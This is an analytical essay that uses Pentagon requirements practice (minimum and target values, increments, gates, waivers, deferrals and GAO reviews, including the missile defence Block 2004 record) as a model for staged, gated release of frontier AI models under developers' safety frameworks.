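# Staged capability release with minimum and target requirements as a model for AI deployment

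## How minimums, targets and increments work

Staged capability release means putting a system into use as a series of versions, each allowed only after it has met a stated requirement. The US Department of Defense has long bought many of its weapons this way. An important requirement in a defence programme has a minimum, which is the lowest acceptable performance, and a target, which is the performance the buyer would like. Each usable version is called an increment, or block. Before an increment goes ahead, officials compare the evidence with the minimum at a decision point, or gate. The person or body with the power to refuse at that point is the gatekeeper.

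Companies that develop the most capable AI models (frontier models) already do something similar, though less formally. They sometimes give a few users access to a model before the public, and many have published policies on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. A developer could go further and release a model in stages, starting each stage only after showing that the model met a safety minimum, meaning a set level of protection. It is less clear whether developers would keep such a commitment under pressure from deadlines and competition. Defence programmes have faced similar pressures for decades, and their rules allow several ways around a minimum.

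### The two values and the space between them

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018), the rulebook for how senior officers approved requirements for new weapons, gives detailed official definitions. A system that performs below its minimum is ineffective or unsuitable in military use, or may be no better than the equipment already in service. The minimum must also be achievable at low to moderate risk, given the programme's expected cost, schedule and technology. It therefore reflects both need and feasibility, and someone who sees only the number cannot tell which of the two decided it.

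The target is a level at which the system would be significantly more useful, but pursuing it brings a higher risk to cost, schedule and technology. Under a Department of Defense glossary definition, gains beyond the target do not justify further spending, and the target may equal the minimum when no improvement above the minimum is worthwhile.

Under the 2018 rules, a sponsor, normally the armed service that wanted the system, proposed the minimum and the target, and a validation authority approved them. For requirements of interest to several services, that authority could be the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of the services' vice chiefs, which could also change either value. This arrangement ended in August 2025, when a Department of Defense memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, told the council to stop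 approving the services' own requirements as far as the law permits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, the change handed requirements back to the services after 22 years. The organisation that wants a weapon now also decides how good it has to be, much as an AI developer does when it writes its own safety policy.

The gap between the minimum and the target is called the trade space. Within it, a programme can give up some performance in one area to improve another, or to save money or time. DOT&E's *Requirements Rationale*, a guidance note from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, includes a sample requirement for a data link between an attack aircraft and a drone. The link must work at 50 kilometres and should work at 100. Suppose that reaching 100 kilometres would take a heavier antenna and another year of work.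 The programme could avoid both by settling for 70 and still meet the requirement.

Most systems have several such requirements, and their values have to make sense together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the example of an aircraft's range, payload and time over the target area. An aircraft that meets each requirement only in isolation may be useless, since it might reach the required range only when it carries no weapons. If the buyer demands the highest figure for all three together, even though no single mission needs that combination, the aircraft may become unaffordable.

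### A gap of one percentage point

In another DOT&E sample, for a US Marine Corps heavy-lift helicopter, the minimum and target are much closer together. In one period of darkness, a unit of 28 aircraft must carry 73 loads, each weighing up to 27,000 pounds, 110 nautical miles from ship to shore. Mission reliability, the probability that the unit succeeds, has a minimum of 89% and a target of 90%.

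If a trial is one night's operation, meeting the target rather than the minimum means one more successful night in every hundred. A designer could therefore give up only one percentage point of reliability for a lighter gearbox, but could give up half the data link's range. The Department of Defense defines a target as an operationally significant step above the minimum. It is hard to see how one night in a hundred meets that definition, and a single value for reliability would have been simpler.

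Testing makes the gap narrower still. To be 95% confident that reliability is at least 89%, testers would need 26 successful nights in a row, and for 90% they would need 29. A test to tell a unit that truly achieves 90% from one that achieves only 89%, with a 5% risk of wrongly crediting the weaker unit and an 80% chance of recognising the better one, would take about 5,900 nights, or sixteen years of nightly operations, and no programme will run it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned sponsors in general terms that probabilities need large samples and that tightly specified values are expensive to test. They suggested continuous measures where these exist, and advised against values such as 0% or 100%, which no finite amount of testing can prove.

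A buyer who considers reliability essential may have good reason to set the minimum and target only one point apart, because the narrow gap shows that almost no reliability can be traded away. But the pressure to compromise then shifts elsewhere, and the test conditions are an obvious place. The same 89% would be much easier to reach with a distance of 60 nautical miles or a second night to finish the job. A minimum is only as strict as its test conditions, which is one reason DOT&E asks for a written explanation of why a requirement exists and what happens if the system misses it.

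### What happens when a system misses its minimum

Only a few requirements, called key performance parameters, count as critical. They are normally stated as a minimum and a target, and two classes of attribute rank below them. By 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required every sponsor to address four subjects at the top level: energy, survivability, sustainment (whether enough of the systems are ready for use) and force protection. Force protection covers the safety of occupants, users and other personnel whom the system might harm, so it is the closest defence counterpart to a safety minimum for AI.

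A missed minimum, even on a key performance parameter, triggers a review rather than automatic cancellation. The validation authority considers the operational risk and whether the system is still useful, and can then approve a lower minimum, change the planned increments or recommend cancellation.

Minimums and targets also change during ordinary development. In the manual's example, a requirement begins with a minimum of 1 and a target of 10. As engineers learn more, these might become 2 and 9, then 2 and 6 by the time of production. If the minimum instead drops to 0.5, the sponsor must seek approval again and justify the reduction. The justification must cover, among other things, whether the weaker system would still be better than the one it replaces, whether it is worth the money to finish, and what it would cost to keep the original minimum.

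The Joint Chiefs encouraged sponsors to ask for a reduction, or "relief", when a requirement drove up costs out of proportion to its benefit. For example, the last 3% of a minimum might take up 15% of the budget, while the operational risk of stopping short was small. This is a sensible way to manage money, but it also means that a minimum in defence is a strong presumption that sponsors can challenge when it becomes expensive.

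A waiver, by contrast, leaves the written requirement in place but gives a particular system formal permission to pass without meeting it. Under the 2018 rules, a sponsor could ask the responsible office to waive a mandatory attribute by arguing that it did not suit the system. The Joint Staff Gatekeeper, an official who mostly controlled documents, granted waivers for exceptions to the approval process itself and attached a memorandum to the programme's file so that later reviewers could trace the decision. The Gatekeeper could choose to replace the memorandum with a database note. These records matter because waivers can cause erosion, the weakening of a minimum in practice, without changing its written value.

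### Increments, gates and deferrals

Pagliano and O'Rourke (2006), in *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs*, compared increments with the older method for the US Congress. Under the older method, the military defined a full requirement and then worked towards a first version that met all of it, which usually took more than ten years for a ship or an aircraft. With increments, the developer quickly builds a first version, or block, that meets part of the requirement, perhaps 50% to 60%. Experience in the field then informs later blocks, until one of them meets the whole requirement. Each block has its own contracts and budget, and goes through four phases, from concept to support in service, each with entrance and exit criteria.

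Reviewers check these criteria at each gate. The National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) counted at least four and potentially five formal decision points in every cycle of the Pentagon's process. The council complained that so many gates slowed software down, when an increment of an information system should deliver something usable in under 18 months.

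An early increment that meets 60% of the full requirement may well fall below a minimum written for the finished system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this if the sponsor had a plan either to upgrade the early versions later or to use them for less demanding missions. This is deferral, which means moving unmet work or tests to a later increment, and it is legitimate at this stage.

The reason for deferring a requirement matters a great deal. In the incremental approach that the National Research Council described, a programme builds early versions with mature technology and postpones whatever depends on technology that is not ready. Many software teams instead use "time-boxing", in which each iteration finishes on schedule and anything the team did not finish in time moves to the next one. This works well for a missing menu option, because users notice the gap and the team can fill it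 a few weeks later. But users may not notice a missing safety test until something goes wrong.

### Planned increments and Boehm's spiral

People often call the whole incremental approach "spiral development", which Pagliano and O'Rourke considered not entirely accurate. The engineer Barry Boehm first published the spiral model of software development in 1985 as a response to the "waterfall" method, in which a team writes the complete specification, then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Boehm's model is driven by risk, whereas earlier methods were driven mainly by documents or code. In each turn of the spiral, the team identifies its objectives, alternatives and constraints, then analyses what could go wrong. Next it builds something, often a prototype, to investigate and reduce those risks, and uses what it learns to plan the next turn.

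Unlike a spiral cycle, an increment always delivers something to users. According to the National Research Council, a 2002 Pentagon memorandum combined the two by placing several spiral cycles inside each increment.

The more important difference is how much anyone knows in advance. With planned increments, the buyer can fix the final capability at the start and assign parts of it to each block. In the more open-ended version, the content of each block depends on whether the technology is developed successfully along the way. This flexibility makes oversight harder, and Pagliano and O'Rourke warned that, years later, Congress might lack clear initial benchmarks for judging the results. Frontier AI is probably closer to the open-ended case, because developers have to test a model to find out much of what it can do. Even if they cannot specify the model in advance, they can still fix the level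 of protection they will require.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The nearest thing to such a commitment is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. The first appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, rates a model as high risk if it gives someone with an ordinary scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Anthropic likewise paired each of its thresholds with a required standard of safeguards.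 METR found nine common elements, though not every framework had all of them:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (its learned parameters) | 11 |
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations designed to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |
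| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies included a way to change their frameworks, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Updates are reasonable in a young field, but a developer that can revise its own framework can also lower its own minimum, and no equivalent of a validation authority has to agree first.

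### Two meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" means different things in defence and AI. Defence documents use it for the minimum a product must reach, and call the target an "objective". A helicopter unit that passes its threshold of 89% has done what its buyer asked and can move towards service. An AI model that passes a capability threshold has become more dangerous, and its developer has to strengthen the safeguards before release or, in some cases, before continuing development. Calling the defence threshold a "minimum" avoids the confusion and leaves "capability threshold" with its AI meaning.

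The comparison with defence therefore works better if the minimum and the target apply to protection, for instance to the share of attempts to obtain weapons advice that the safeguards block. The increments then apply to the model's abilities, or to the number and kind of people who have access to it. A capability threshold, which is the wrong counterpart for a defence minimum, instead determines which safety minimum applies, so a more dangerous model must meet a higher one. The gatekeeper compares evidence about the safeguards with that minimum and allows or refuses the next increment. Above the minimum, the developer may trade protection against cost, speed or the number of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

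Existing frameworks supply only part of this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told sponsors to write requirements that were quantifiable, measurable and testable. But in the passages that METR collected, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". With such wording, whoever approves a release must decide what is sufficient at the moment of release, when the pressure to approve is greatest. Numerical requirements would help. AI developers have an advantage over helicopter testers because they can run thousands of automated attacks on a model overnight, though it is hard to make those attacks resemble what a determined person would try.

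Deferring requirements may also work badly for AI. A helicopter that lifts half the required load is still useful for lighter work, and the armed service that accepted it bears most of the consequences of the shortfall. But a half-finished safeguard may not stop a capable attacker at all, and the people harmed may have had no part in the decision to release the model. The closest AI equivalent of a "less demanding mission" is probably release to a small group of vetted users. Even then, the developer would need a safety minimum that covers misuse by those users and theft of the model.

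## The Pentagon's incremental buying policy and its overall record

In October 2000, the US Department of Defense made buying weapons in increments its preferred approach, under the name "evolutionary acquisition". It hoped to end the long delays of the older single-step method, under which many programmes spent years in development waiting for technologies to mature. The policy's overall record since then is poor. However, many of the programmes behind that record used the name without following the method, so they are better evidence about weak gates than about buying in increments.

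### What the policies of 2000 and 2003 required

Dillard and Ford (2007) quote the main policy documents in *From Amorphous to Defined*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School. Under the 2000 policy, a programme would first field a "militarily useful capability", called Block I, using proven technology and manufacturing methods, followed by Blocks II, III and beyond. In May 2003 the Pentagon officially named the planned version of this approach "incremental development" and the open-ended version "spiral development". It preferred spiral development, in which the final requirement emerges from demonstrations and users' feedback, even though it is much harder to write a minimum for a finished system that nobody has yet defined.

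In June 2003, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave each increment its own minimums and targets, which the sponsor set with advice from users. RAND's *Evolutionary Acquisition* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, described the idea more simply: early increments would deliver the minimum capability and later ones would build up to the target. The difference matters because a separate minimum for each increment can be enforced at every gate, whereas a programme with only an initial minimum can drop everything after it without failing.

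Congress set stricter conditions in a law of December 2002, which barred a spiral programme from proceeding into acquisition until it had met specific performance parameters, including measurable exit criteria. The law also required the Pentagon to issue guidance on how this would be independently checked. *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that part of the guidance unclear. The Pentagon replied that the independent check came from the milestone decision authority, the senior official who decides whether a programme may proceed, which meant that this official would be verifying the evidence for their own decision.

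### Three knowledge points

GAO had spent six years visiting companies such as Toyota, Boeing, Caterpillar and Hewlett-Packard to learn how they developed new products. It found that successful firms stopped at three "knowledge points" and spent more money only when they had learned enough to justify it.

| Knowledge point | What the developer must know | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | The customer's needs match the available technology, engineering knowledge, time and money | Technologies that work in their intended environment; a preliminary design |
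| Before building and demonstrating the full system | The design is stable and performs as required | 90% of engineering drawings ready for the factory; prototype tests |
| Start of production | The factory can meet cost, schedule and quality targets, and the product is reliable | Manufacturing processes under statistical control |

A minimum in a requirements document sets how well a system must perform, while a knowledge point sets how much the buyer must have learned before going further. A programme needs both, because a demanding minimum gives little protection if officials can approve the next stage before anyone has tested the system against it.

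The May 2003 policy had review points in roughly the same places, but GAO found that it lacked measurable criteria to control the decisions. For the design review, the policy suggested that officials consider the share of drawings completed, but it didn't require a particular share. It said there should be "no significant manufacturing risks" before early production, but didn't define the phrase. GAO listed seven controls that companies used at the production decision and found only one in the policy, the requirement to hold a review.

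GAO asked the Pentagon to add criteria and to justify any decision to go ahead without meeting them, both in the programme's decision memorandum and in a report to Congress. The Pentagon replied that its existing controls were sufficient. It agreed to record its reasons internally but refused to report them to Congress.

### Results in 23 programmes

Three years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) examined 23 major programmes that had entered development under the new policy between October 2000 and December 2004. The sample excluded ships. It also excluded space and missile defence programmes, which followed their own rules and accounted for about 35% of the development budget in 2003.

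By December 2005, ten of the 23 programmes were already expected to cost over 30% more to develop than planned or to make their first delivery at least a year late. The total development cost of all 23 had risen from $83 billion to $106 billion, or 28%, with nearly all of the increase coming from those ten. The average time to a first usable capability had grown from 77 months to 88. Programmes begun in the 1970s had overrun by 30%, so the new policy had made little visible difference. Most of the other thirteen programmes still had more than half of their development to come.

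Most of the programmes had not followed the policy. Nearly 80% skipped the first major review. Of the 18 for which GAO had data on technology, 13 entered development with at least one critical technology less mature than the policy required. The Army's Future Combat System, a planned family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors, entered development in 2003 with only 19% of its critical technologies mature. In less than three years, its estimated development cost rose by 48% and its first delivery slipped by four years.

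GAO studied nine of the programmes in detail to see whether they really used increments. Five claimed to but did not, three had never intended to, and one, a guided weapon called the Small Diameter Bomb, met all the criteria. That programme had no cost growth and no delay by the end of 2005. Six other programmes in the sample had the same record, including a Navy maritime patrol aircraft that had entered development with none of its critical technologies mature. It was too early to tell these programmes apart by their results, so the bomb's record is little evidence in favour of increments.

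The review is more informative about how the gates were weakened. An official responsible for checking technology assessments told GAO that the office generally accepted immature technologies if the programme had a plan to mature them by the design review. Programmes could therefore pass the gate with a plan instead of evidence, and do the work afterwards. The Pentagon had also promised in 2003 to give written reasons, but in most of the nine cases the decision maker noted only that the programme was ready to proceed. Congress responded with a law requiring the decision maker to certify technology maturity, among other things, before development began. GAO pointed out that the law set no criteria for the later gates.

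### Two programmes that did better

The best evidence for the method comes from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), which compared five software-heavy programmes. GAO checked whether each one worked in manageable steps, followed disciplined development processes with reviews at each gate, and used meaningful measurements to track progress. It assessed the three programmes that did none of this as they were before the Pentagon restructured them.

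| Programme | Used all three practices | Growth in estimated development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile | Yes | 7.6% |
| F/A-18 C/D fighter | Yes | 36.4% |
| SBIRS missile-warning satellites | No | 88% |
| F/A-22 fighter | No | 127% |
| Comanche helicopter | No | 231% |

The Tomahawk's developers checked one another's work at every stage and reported monthly on cost, schedule, testing and defects, and the Navy used the trends in those reports to manage the programme. The F/A-18 team analysed its requirements thoroughly before starting a software upgrade and worked out what each proposed change would cost before accepting it. The SBIRS team, by contrast, accepted new requirements without limit. It had also counted on reusing software from an earlier programme, and discovered late that very little of it was usable.

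These differences are large, but five programmes are too few to show that the practices caused them. Even if the practices made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two programmes using them had the two lowest figures. Each programme also used either all three practices or none, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped. Above all, the successful programmes had easier jobs. The Navy was improving a missile and updating the software of an aircraft already in service, while the other three teams were attempting very large improvements in performance. GAO nevertheless concluded that the practices had influenced the outcomes, although it presented its table of results only as showing how the two "correlate". The F/A-18's 36.4% would also have counted as a serious overrun by the standard GAO used in 2006.

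The history of the F/A-22 is more persuasive because it follows one programme over time. GAO had judged its software plan to be generally sound, partly because the team would move on when the work was ready rather than on fixed dates. By 1994, the programme had already stopped following many parts of that plan. Staff told GAO that cost and schedule pressures had kept them from applying disciplined processes uniformly. Poor discipline probably caused some of the later trouble, but the pressure came first. An AI developer with a good release policy and a competitor about to launch would be in a similar position.

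### The costs of dividing a project

Incremental development has risks even when a programme uses it properly. Dillard and Ford built a computer simulation of a development project and compared a single-step approach with several overlapping blocks. The blocks delivered a first version sooner, but meeting all the requirements took longer and cost more than with a single step. There was also a high risk that the project in blocks would still be incomplete when the single-step project had finished.

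The delay arises because several blocks are under way at once and need the same people. Teams duplicate or redo work, managers face more decisions at once, and each block adds contracts, reviews and tests. Relieving one bottleneck often creates another. Once the blocks are in service, the military has to maintain several versions of the same equipment.

The simulation probably makes increments look somewhat worse than they are, because both approaches had to satisfy the same requirements. One of the main attractions of increments is that users may try an early version and find that they do not need the rest. The study's two historical cases are not decisive either, since the maturity of the technology could explain both results. The Army's ATACMS missile was developed in several versions from mature technology and arrived on budget and on schedule, although a later production change caused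 a missile failure and an expensive refit. The Javelin anti-tank missile was developed to full capability in one step with immature technology, and overran badly. Dillard and Ford thought the policy was mainly about limiting a project to what proven technology could do.

They also suggested which products suit the method. Good candidates are easy to change, cost almost nothing to reproduce and have requirements that a developer can meet by degrees. Poor candidates include systems that must be safe enough to carry people and systems with binary requirements. A frontier AI model belongs to both groups. Its developer can change it quickly and copy it cheaply, but protecting its weights is close to a binary requirement, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

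### Space programmes

RAND studied five space-related programmes that the Pentagon had restructured around increments, including a new generation of GPS satellites and a space-based radar. The researchers called their findings tentative because all five programmes were at a very early stage. They relied mainly on interviews with officials in 2004 and had no finished hardware to judge.

Programme managers found it hard to define increments that would each be useful and together lead to the full capability. Continuous feedback from users was supposed to refine the requirements, but it could instead add demands that were sometimes incompatible, particularly on the radar, which had several groups of users. Managers also expected to end up with many versions of the same system. Cost analysts mostly liked the approach, but some worried that the Air Force would commit to a large programme before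 it understood the full cost.

Politicians and the officials responsible for requirements and costs also pressed the managers hard to describe the later stages in more detail than the managers thought possible. As a result, many programmes that had begun with an open-ended spiral were moving towards planned increments, or even towards a traditional single step with upgrades. RAND concluded that the Pentagon probably could not carry out its preferred method on major space programmes in the conditions of the time. Those who pay for a staged programme reasonably want to know where it will end, but a developer who has to promise the final result at the start loses much of the benefit of working in stages.

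### From increments to iterations

In 2020 the Pentagon reorganised its buying rules into several routes, so that a programme could choose one to fit its needs. The "middle tier" route is for fielding a prototype or a proven system within five years. Programmes on this route did not have to follow the procedures of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the committee that approved many minimum requirements. Some requirements therefore bypassed central approval well before the 2025 reforms.

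GAO's own advice changed too. Slides presenting its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* list "linear, incremental development" among traditional practices and "iterative, agile development" among the new ones. In the iterative approach, a team repeatedly designs, tests and produces, using feedback from users each time. It starts with a minimum viable product, an initial set of capabilities that customers find worth having, and keeps improving it after delivery. The contents of a minimum viable product depend on what the team learns from users, whereas officials fix a defence minimum beforehand and must approve any reduction. Revising features along the way is sensible, but it is dangerous if those features include safeguards.

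GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) found a full iterative structure only in the armed services' policies for software. Of the nine programmes it examined, one had removed some capabilities to meet its schedule and had no plan to restore them. The removal did not lead to earlier delivery. Officials running another programme regarded their whole system as the minimum viable product. In its annual assessment of June 2025, GAO again reported that few programmes planned to establish a minimum viable product, although most were using modular designs that make parts easier to replace.

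### The 85% solution

In a speech on 7 November 2025 to an audience that included defence executives, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would be open to buying "the 85% solution" and working with industry towards 100% over time, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster in speech* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth announces weapons acquisitions overhaul ‘to operate on a wartime footing’* reported that he also wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that a good weapon today protects soldiers better than a perfect one that never arrives. PBS's *Hegseth delivers remarks at National War College* reported that some experts feared the military would end up with systems that did not work as expected.

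The official documents support the emphasis on speed. *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, a press release from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, lists the memos Hegseth referred to. Hastings (2026) quotes the main acquisition memo as saying that "speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle". The separate memo on requirements, which the department first issued in August and reissued on the day of the speech, contains no 85% figure.

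It is also unclear what the 85% would be a percentage of. For the data link described earlier, with a minimum of 50 kilometres and a target of 100, 85% of the target is 85 kilometres, well above the minimum. For the helicopter unit, whose reliability has a minimum of 89% and a target of 90%, 85% of the target is 76.5%, so the unit would fail on nearly one night in four instead of the one in nine that the minimum allows. The same slogan can therefore describe a sensible trade above the minimum or a serious breach of it. Under the 2003 rules, the minimum for each increment would have determined whether 85% was acceptable, at least on paper.

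The requirements memo does not mention minimums, targets or key performance parameters, but it orders the Joint Staff to rescind, within 120 days, the manuals that governed them. Each service is to review its own process, give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and remove reviews and approvals that add little value. A service can still set a strict minimum, but it no longer needs the joint council's approval to lower one unless the law requires a joint decision. The council is instead to rank the military's most important operational problems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quoted a service official who welcomed the extra speed but wondered whether it was "in the right direction".

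It is too early to judge the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covered 104 of the most expensive programmes, many of which began years before the reforms. The average time for a major programme to deliver a capability had risen to more than twelve years. The samples differ, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 88 months of 2006, but there is no sign of the faster delivery the Pentagon hoped for in 2000. Even on the middle-tier route, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. GAO recommended that such programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The Pentagon had already told programme managers in its 2003 policy to demonstrate their technologies before a programme began.

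## Missile defence: a fixed date without fixed minimums

In 2002 the United States began building a national missile defence in two-year blocks. The first, Block 2004, ended on 31 December 2005. The president had set a date for it to enter service, but the system did not have to reach any minimum performance first.

The most important weapon in the block was the ground-based interceptor. After satellites detect a missile launch and radars track the warhead, a rocket launched from Alaska or California carries a "kill vehicle" into space, which steers itself into the warhead. The two meet at about 10 kilometres per second. Warships with the Aegis radar system carry a smaller interceptor, the Standard Missile-3, to use against shorter-range missiles.

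### Why the programme had no minimums

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency with a memo of 2 January 2002. *Missile Defense Roles and Responsibilities* (2022), published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, reprints the memo and the internal debate preceding it. Rumsfeld exempted missile defence from the normal requirements process and cancelled the services' existing requirements for it. Instead, the agency's director would set goals and could trade performance between parts of the system.

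In November 2001, Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had explained to Rumsfeld that this would mean giving up the normal process, in which the services and the Joint Staff set the performance needed against a specified threat and nobody could authorise deployment until the system achieved it. Aldridge thought that process worked for a single product such as the F-22 fighter, but less well for a collection of radars, interceptors and command centres. He proposed that the developers say what they could provide and that senior officials then decide whether it was worth deploying.

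The Joint Staff formally objected, and the Army also wanted to keep the normal process. Even the Air Force, which supported the plan, believed the agency could work from approved requirements and still be flexible. The officials who drafted the memo recommended no changes because these proposals would have reduced the flexibility they wanted.

There was some reason to want flexible requirements. Kadish (2001), the general in charge of the programme, told Congress that the previous programme had rested on "rigid military requirements" and had to work almost perfectly from the start, and that the new one was "not a rush to deploy untested systems". GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) also considered flexible requirements good practice, but only until a developer starts integrating the technologies in a block.

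Rumsfeld's memo provided for firm requirements and operational testing once a service took over a weapon for full production, but it also allowed the Secretary to deploy test equipment before then in an emergency. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, from the watchdog group POGO, objected that the agency had escaped the rule that a weapon must meet set requirements before the Pentagon buys it.

### The order to begin fielding in 2004

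Block 2004 was originally supposed to produce a test bed for new sensors and weapons. The agency had an eight-step plan that resembled GAO's knowledge points. At the end of the block, the agency could continue the work, hand it to a military service or cancel it.

President George W. Bush changed the purpose of the block on 16 December 2002. His order, which the White House published as *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), told the Pentagon to begin deployment in 2004 and cited North Korea's missile programme among other threats. The system would have no "final, fixed" design and would improve over time. Five days before the order, a kill vehicle had failed to separate from its rocket during a test, the third failure in eight attempts.

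In an announcement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *President Bush Announcement on Missile Defence Deployments, December 17*, the Pentagon promised "up to 20" ground-based and "up to 20" sea-based interceptors in 2004 and 2005. These figures were maximums, so the Pentagon could have kept its promise without fielding any interceptors.

The ground-based programme had reached only the third of its eight steps, at which a pilot production line had made the first components. The agency's plan allowed it to field a weapon early from that point by doing the remaining stages at the same time. It therefore matured the technology and designed, tested and produced the system within two years. In April 2003, GAO warned that the rockets had not yet flown in the form planned for deployment and that the tests had used stand-in parts under undemanding conditions. The agency also had no plan to test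 its main tracking radar in Alaska against a missile in flight.

The president had therefore approved deployment before most of the evidence for a gate existed, and there was no minimum to compare it with.

### What the first block delivered

The agency fielded an initial system by the end of September 2004, faster than it had originally planned. GAO reviewed the completed block in March 2006 and compared the equipment available for use with the agency's successive goals.

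| Equipment | Goal, February 2003 | Goal, February 2004 | Goal, mid-2005 | Available, December 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors | Up to 20 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Aegis interceptors | Up to 20 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Aegis destroyers upgraded | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Aegis cruisers upgraded | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Radars | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

An explosion at a subcontractor's plant stopped production of one of the two rockets for the ground-based interceptors, and the other supplier could not make up the shortfall. After two failed flight tests, the agency set more interceptors aside for ground testing. Technical and quality problems then slowed production further.

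The Aegis programme delivered one missile more than its final goal, but less than half of the original number. The extra missile had been meant for a test that the programme no longer needed. The number of destroyers fell for a different reason. The programme had originally defined its block by content, so the block would end when the last of 15 ships was ready. The agency corrected the goal to match its two-year definition of a block, which removed five ships.

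The Pentagon complained that GAO should have used the 2005 goals instead of the 2003 ones. GAO replied that goals lose their validity if an organisation keeps changing them to match its performance. GAO was right to keep the 2003 goals, since they were what the agency had told Congress to expect.

### How deferral held down the overrun

In February 2003 the agency estimated that Block 2004 would cost $6.7 billion. By early 2006 it expected to spend $7.7 billion, about 14% more, for half as many ground-based interceptors as planned. About $810 million of the total was for keeping the equipment running in 2006 and 2007, which the agency said it had been unable to estimate fully at the start. Without that spending, the block would have been about 2% over its original goal.

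The 2% overrun is misleadingly low because the agency had moved unfinished work, and its cost, into Block 2006. The main contractor for the ground-based system would do more development and installation in fiscal year 2006, and in 2007 would verify how well the fielded equipment worked. GAO gave no total for the deferred work, so the true overrun is unknown, but the contractor's accounts suggest it was considerably higher. The contractor exceeded its fiscal year 2005 budget by 25%, and GAO expected the whole contract, which covered more than one block, to finish between $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion over budget.

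After the test failures, the agency also deferred work on two radars, a floating one in the Pacific and another at Fylingdales in England. It spent the money, about $115 million, on a more cautious test plan and moved the cost of finishing the radars to Block 2006. By law, the agency's director could decide whether such a change was significant enough to report to Congress.

### Ten interceptors of unknown reliability

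The agency had set classified performance goals for Block 2004 and never changed them, though it did change the quantities. They included a numerical probability of stopping an attack, the area the system would protect and the area from which an enemy could not successfully launch. But deployment did not depend on reaching these targets.

The agency also could not tell whether it had reached its goals. It planned nine flight tests for fiscal year 2005 and completed two successfully. In two others, the ground-based interceptor failed to leave its silo. Every successful intercept by the ground-based system had used surrogate or prototype parts, so no interceptor of the kind then on alert had ever hit a target. The agency relied on simulations instead, but lacked the flight data to check them.

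This mattered because the probability of a hit determines how many missiles a small stock of interceptors can stop. Suppose that each interceptor has a 62.5% chance of hitting, the rate implied by three failures in eight tests, and that each result is independent. Firing four interceptors at one warhead would give a 98% chance of destroying it. The United States had ten interceptors, enough to fire four at each of two warheads and have two left. If the chance of a hit were only 30%, it would take eleven interceptors to reach 98% against a single warhead.

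The assumption that interceptors fail independently is also optimistic, because those with the same faulty part may all fail in the same way. Investigators traced the December 2002 failure to a broken pin on a circuit board. Engineers had removed the foam that protected the board from vibration, partly to make manufacturing easier. In one of the 2005 failures, the arms holding the interceptor did not fully retract because a part had corroded. Safety officials said simple quality checks would have caught the problem.

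The agency's auditors then could not determine how reliable the kill vehicle's design was, and found that its manufacturer could not build a consistent product. Programme officials told GAO that they had become inattentive to quality control as they sped up the schedule. Of the $407 million in performance fees available to the main contractor in fiscal year 2005, only $9 million depended on good quality assurance and management of suppliers, and the contractor earned $2.1 million of that $9 million. Officials recommended removing the first nine deployed interceptors from their silos in 2007 to replace questionable parts.

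### The case for fielding early

Rumsfeld mainly argued that the country had no defence against long-range missiles. At a briefing on 17 December 2002, he said that being able to stop a few of them would be "better than nothing". He was careful not to promise more, and avoided the Pentagon's formal term "initial capability" because it had a strict meaning. He expected even a limited defence to deter an enemy, though only to the extent that it worked.

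The argument for fielding interceptors early is serious. If North Korea had launched a missile in 2005, an interceptor with a 30% chance of hitting it would have been far better than none, and the normal process might have taken many more years, as it did for other weapons. But the president did not have to choose between ten hastily built interceptors and no protection, because Rumsfeld's memo already allowed the Secretary to use test equipment in an emergency. A test bed with fewer interceptors and more flight tests would have given some protection and a much better estimate of how reliable it was.

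Rumsfeld also argued that the military learns by using unfinished equipment, citing the Predator drone, which was flying over Afghanistan while still in development. The comparison is weak because the military gets new information from every drone flight, but an interceptor waiting in a silo provides very little evidence of whether it will hit its target. For the ground-based system, the military had to get that evidence from tests, which were behind schedule.

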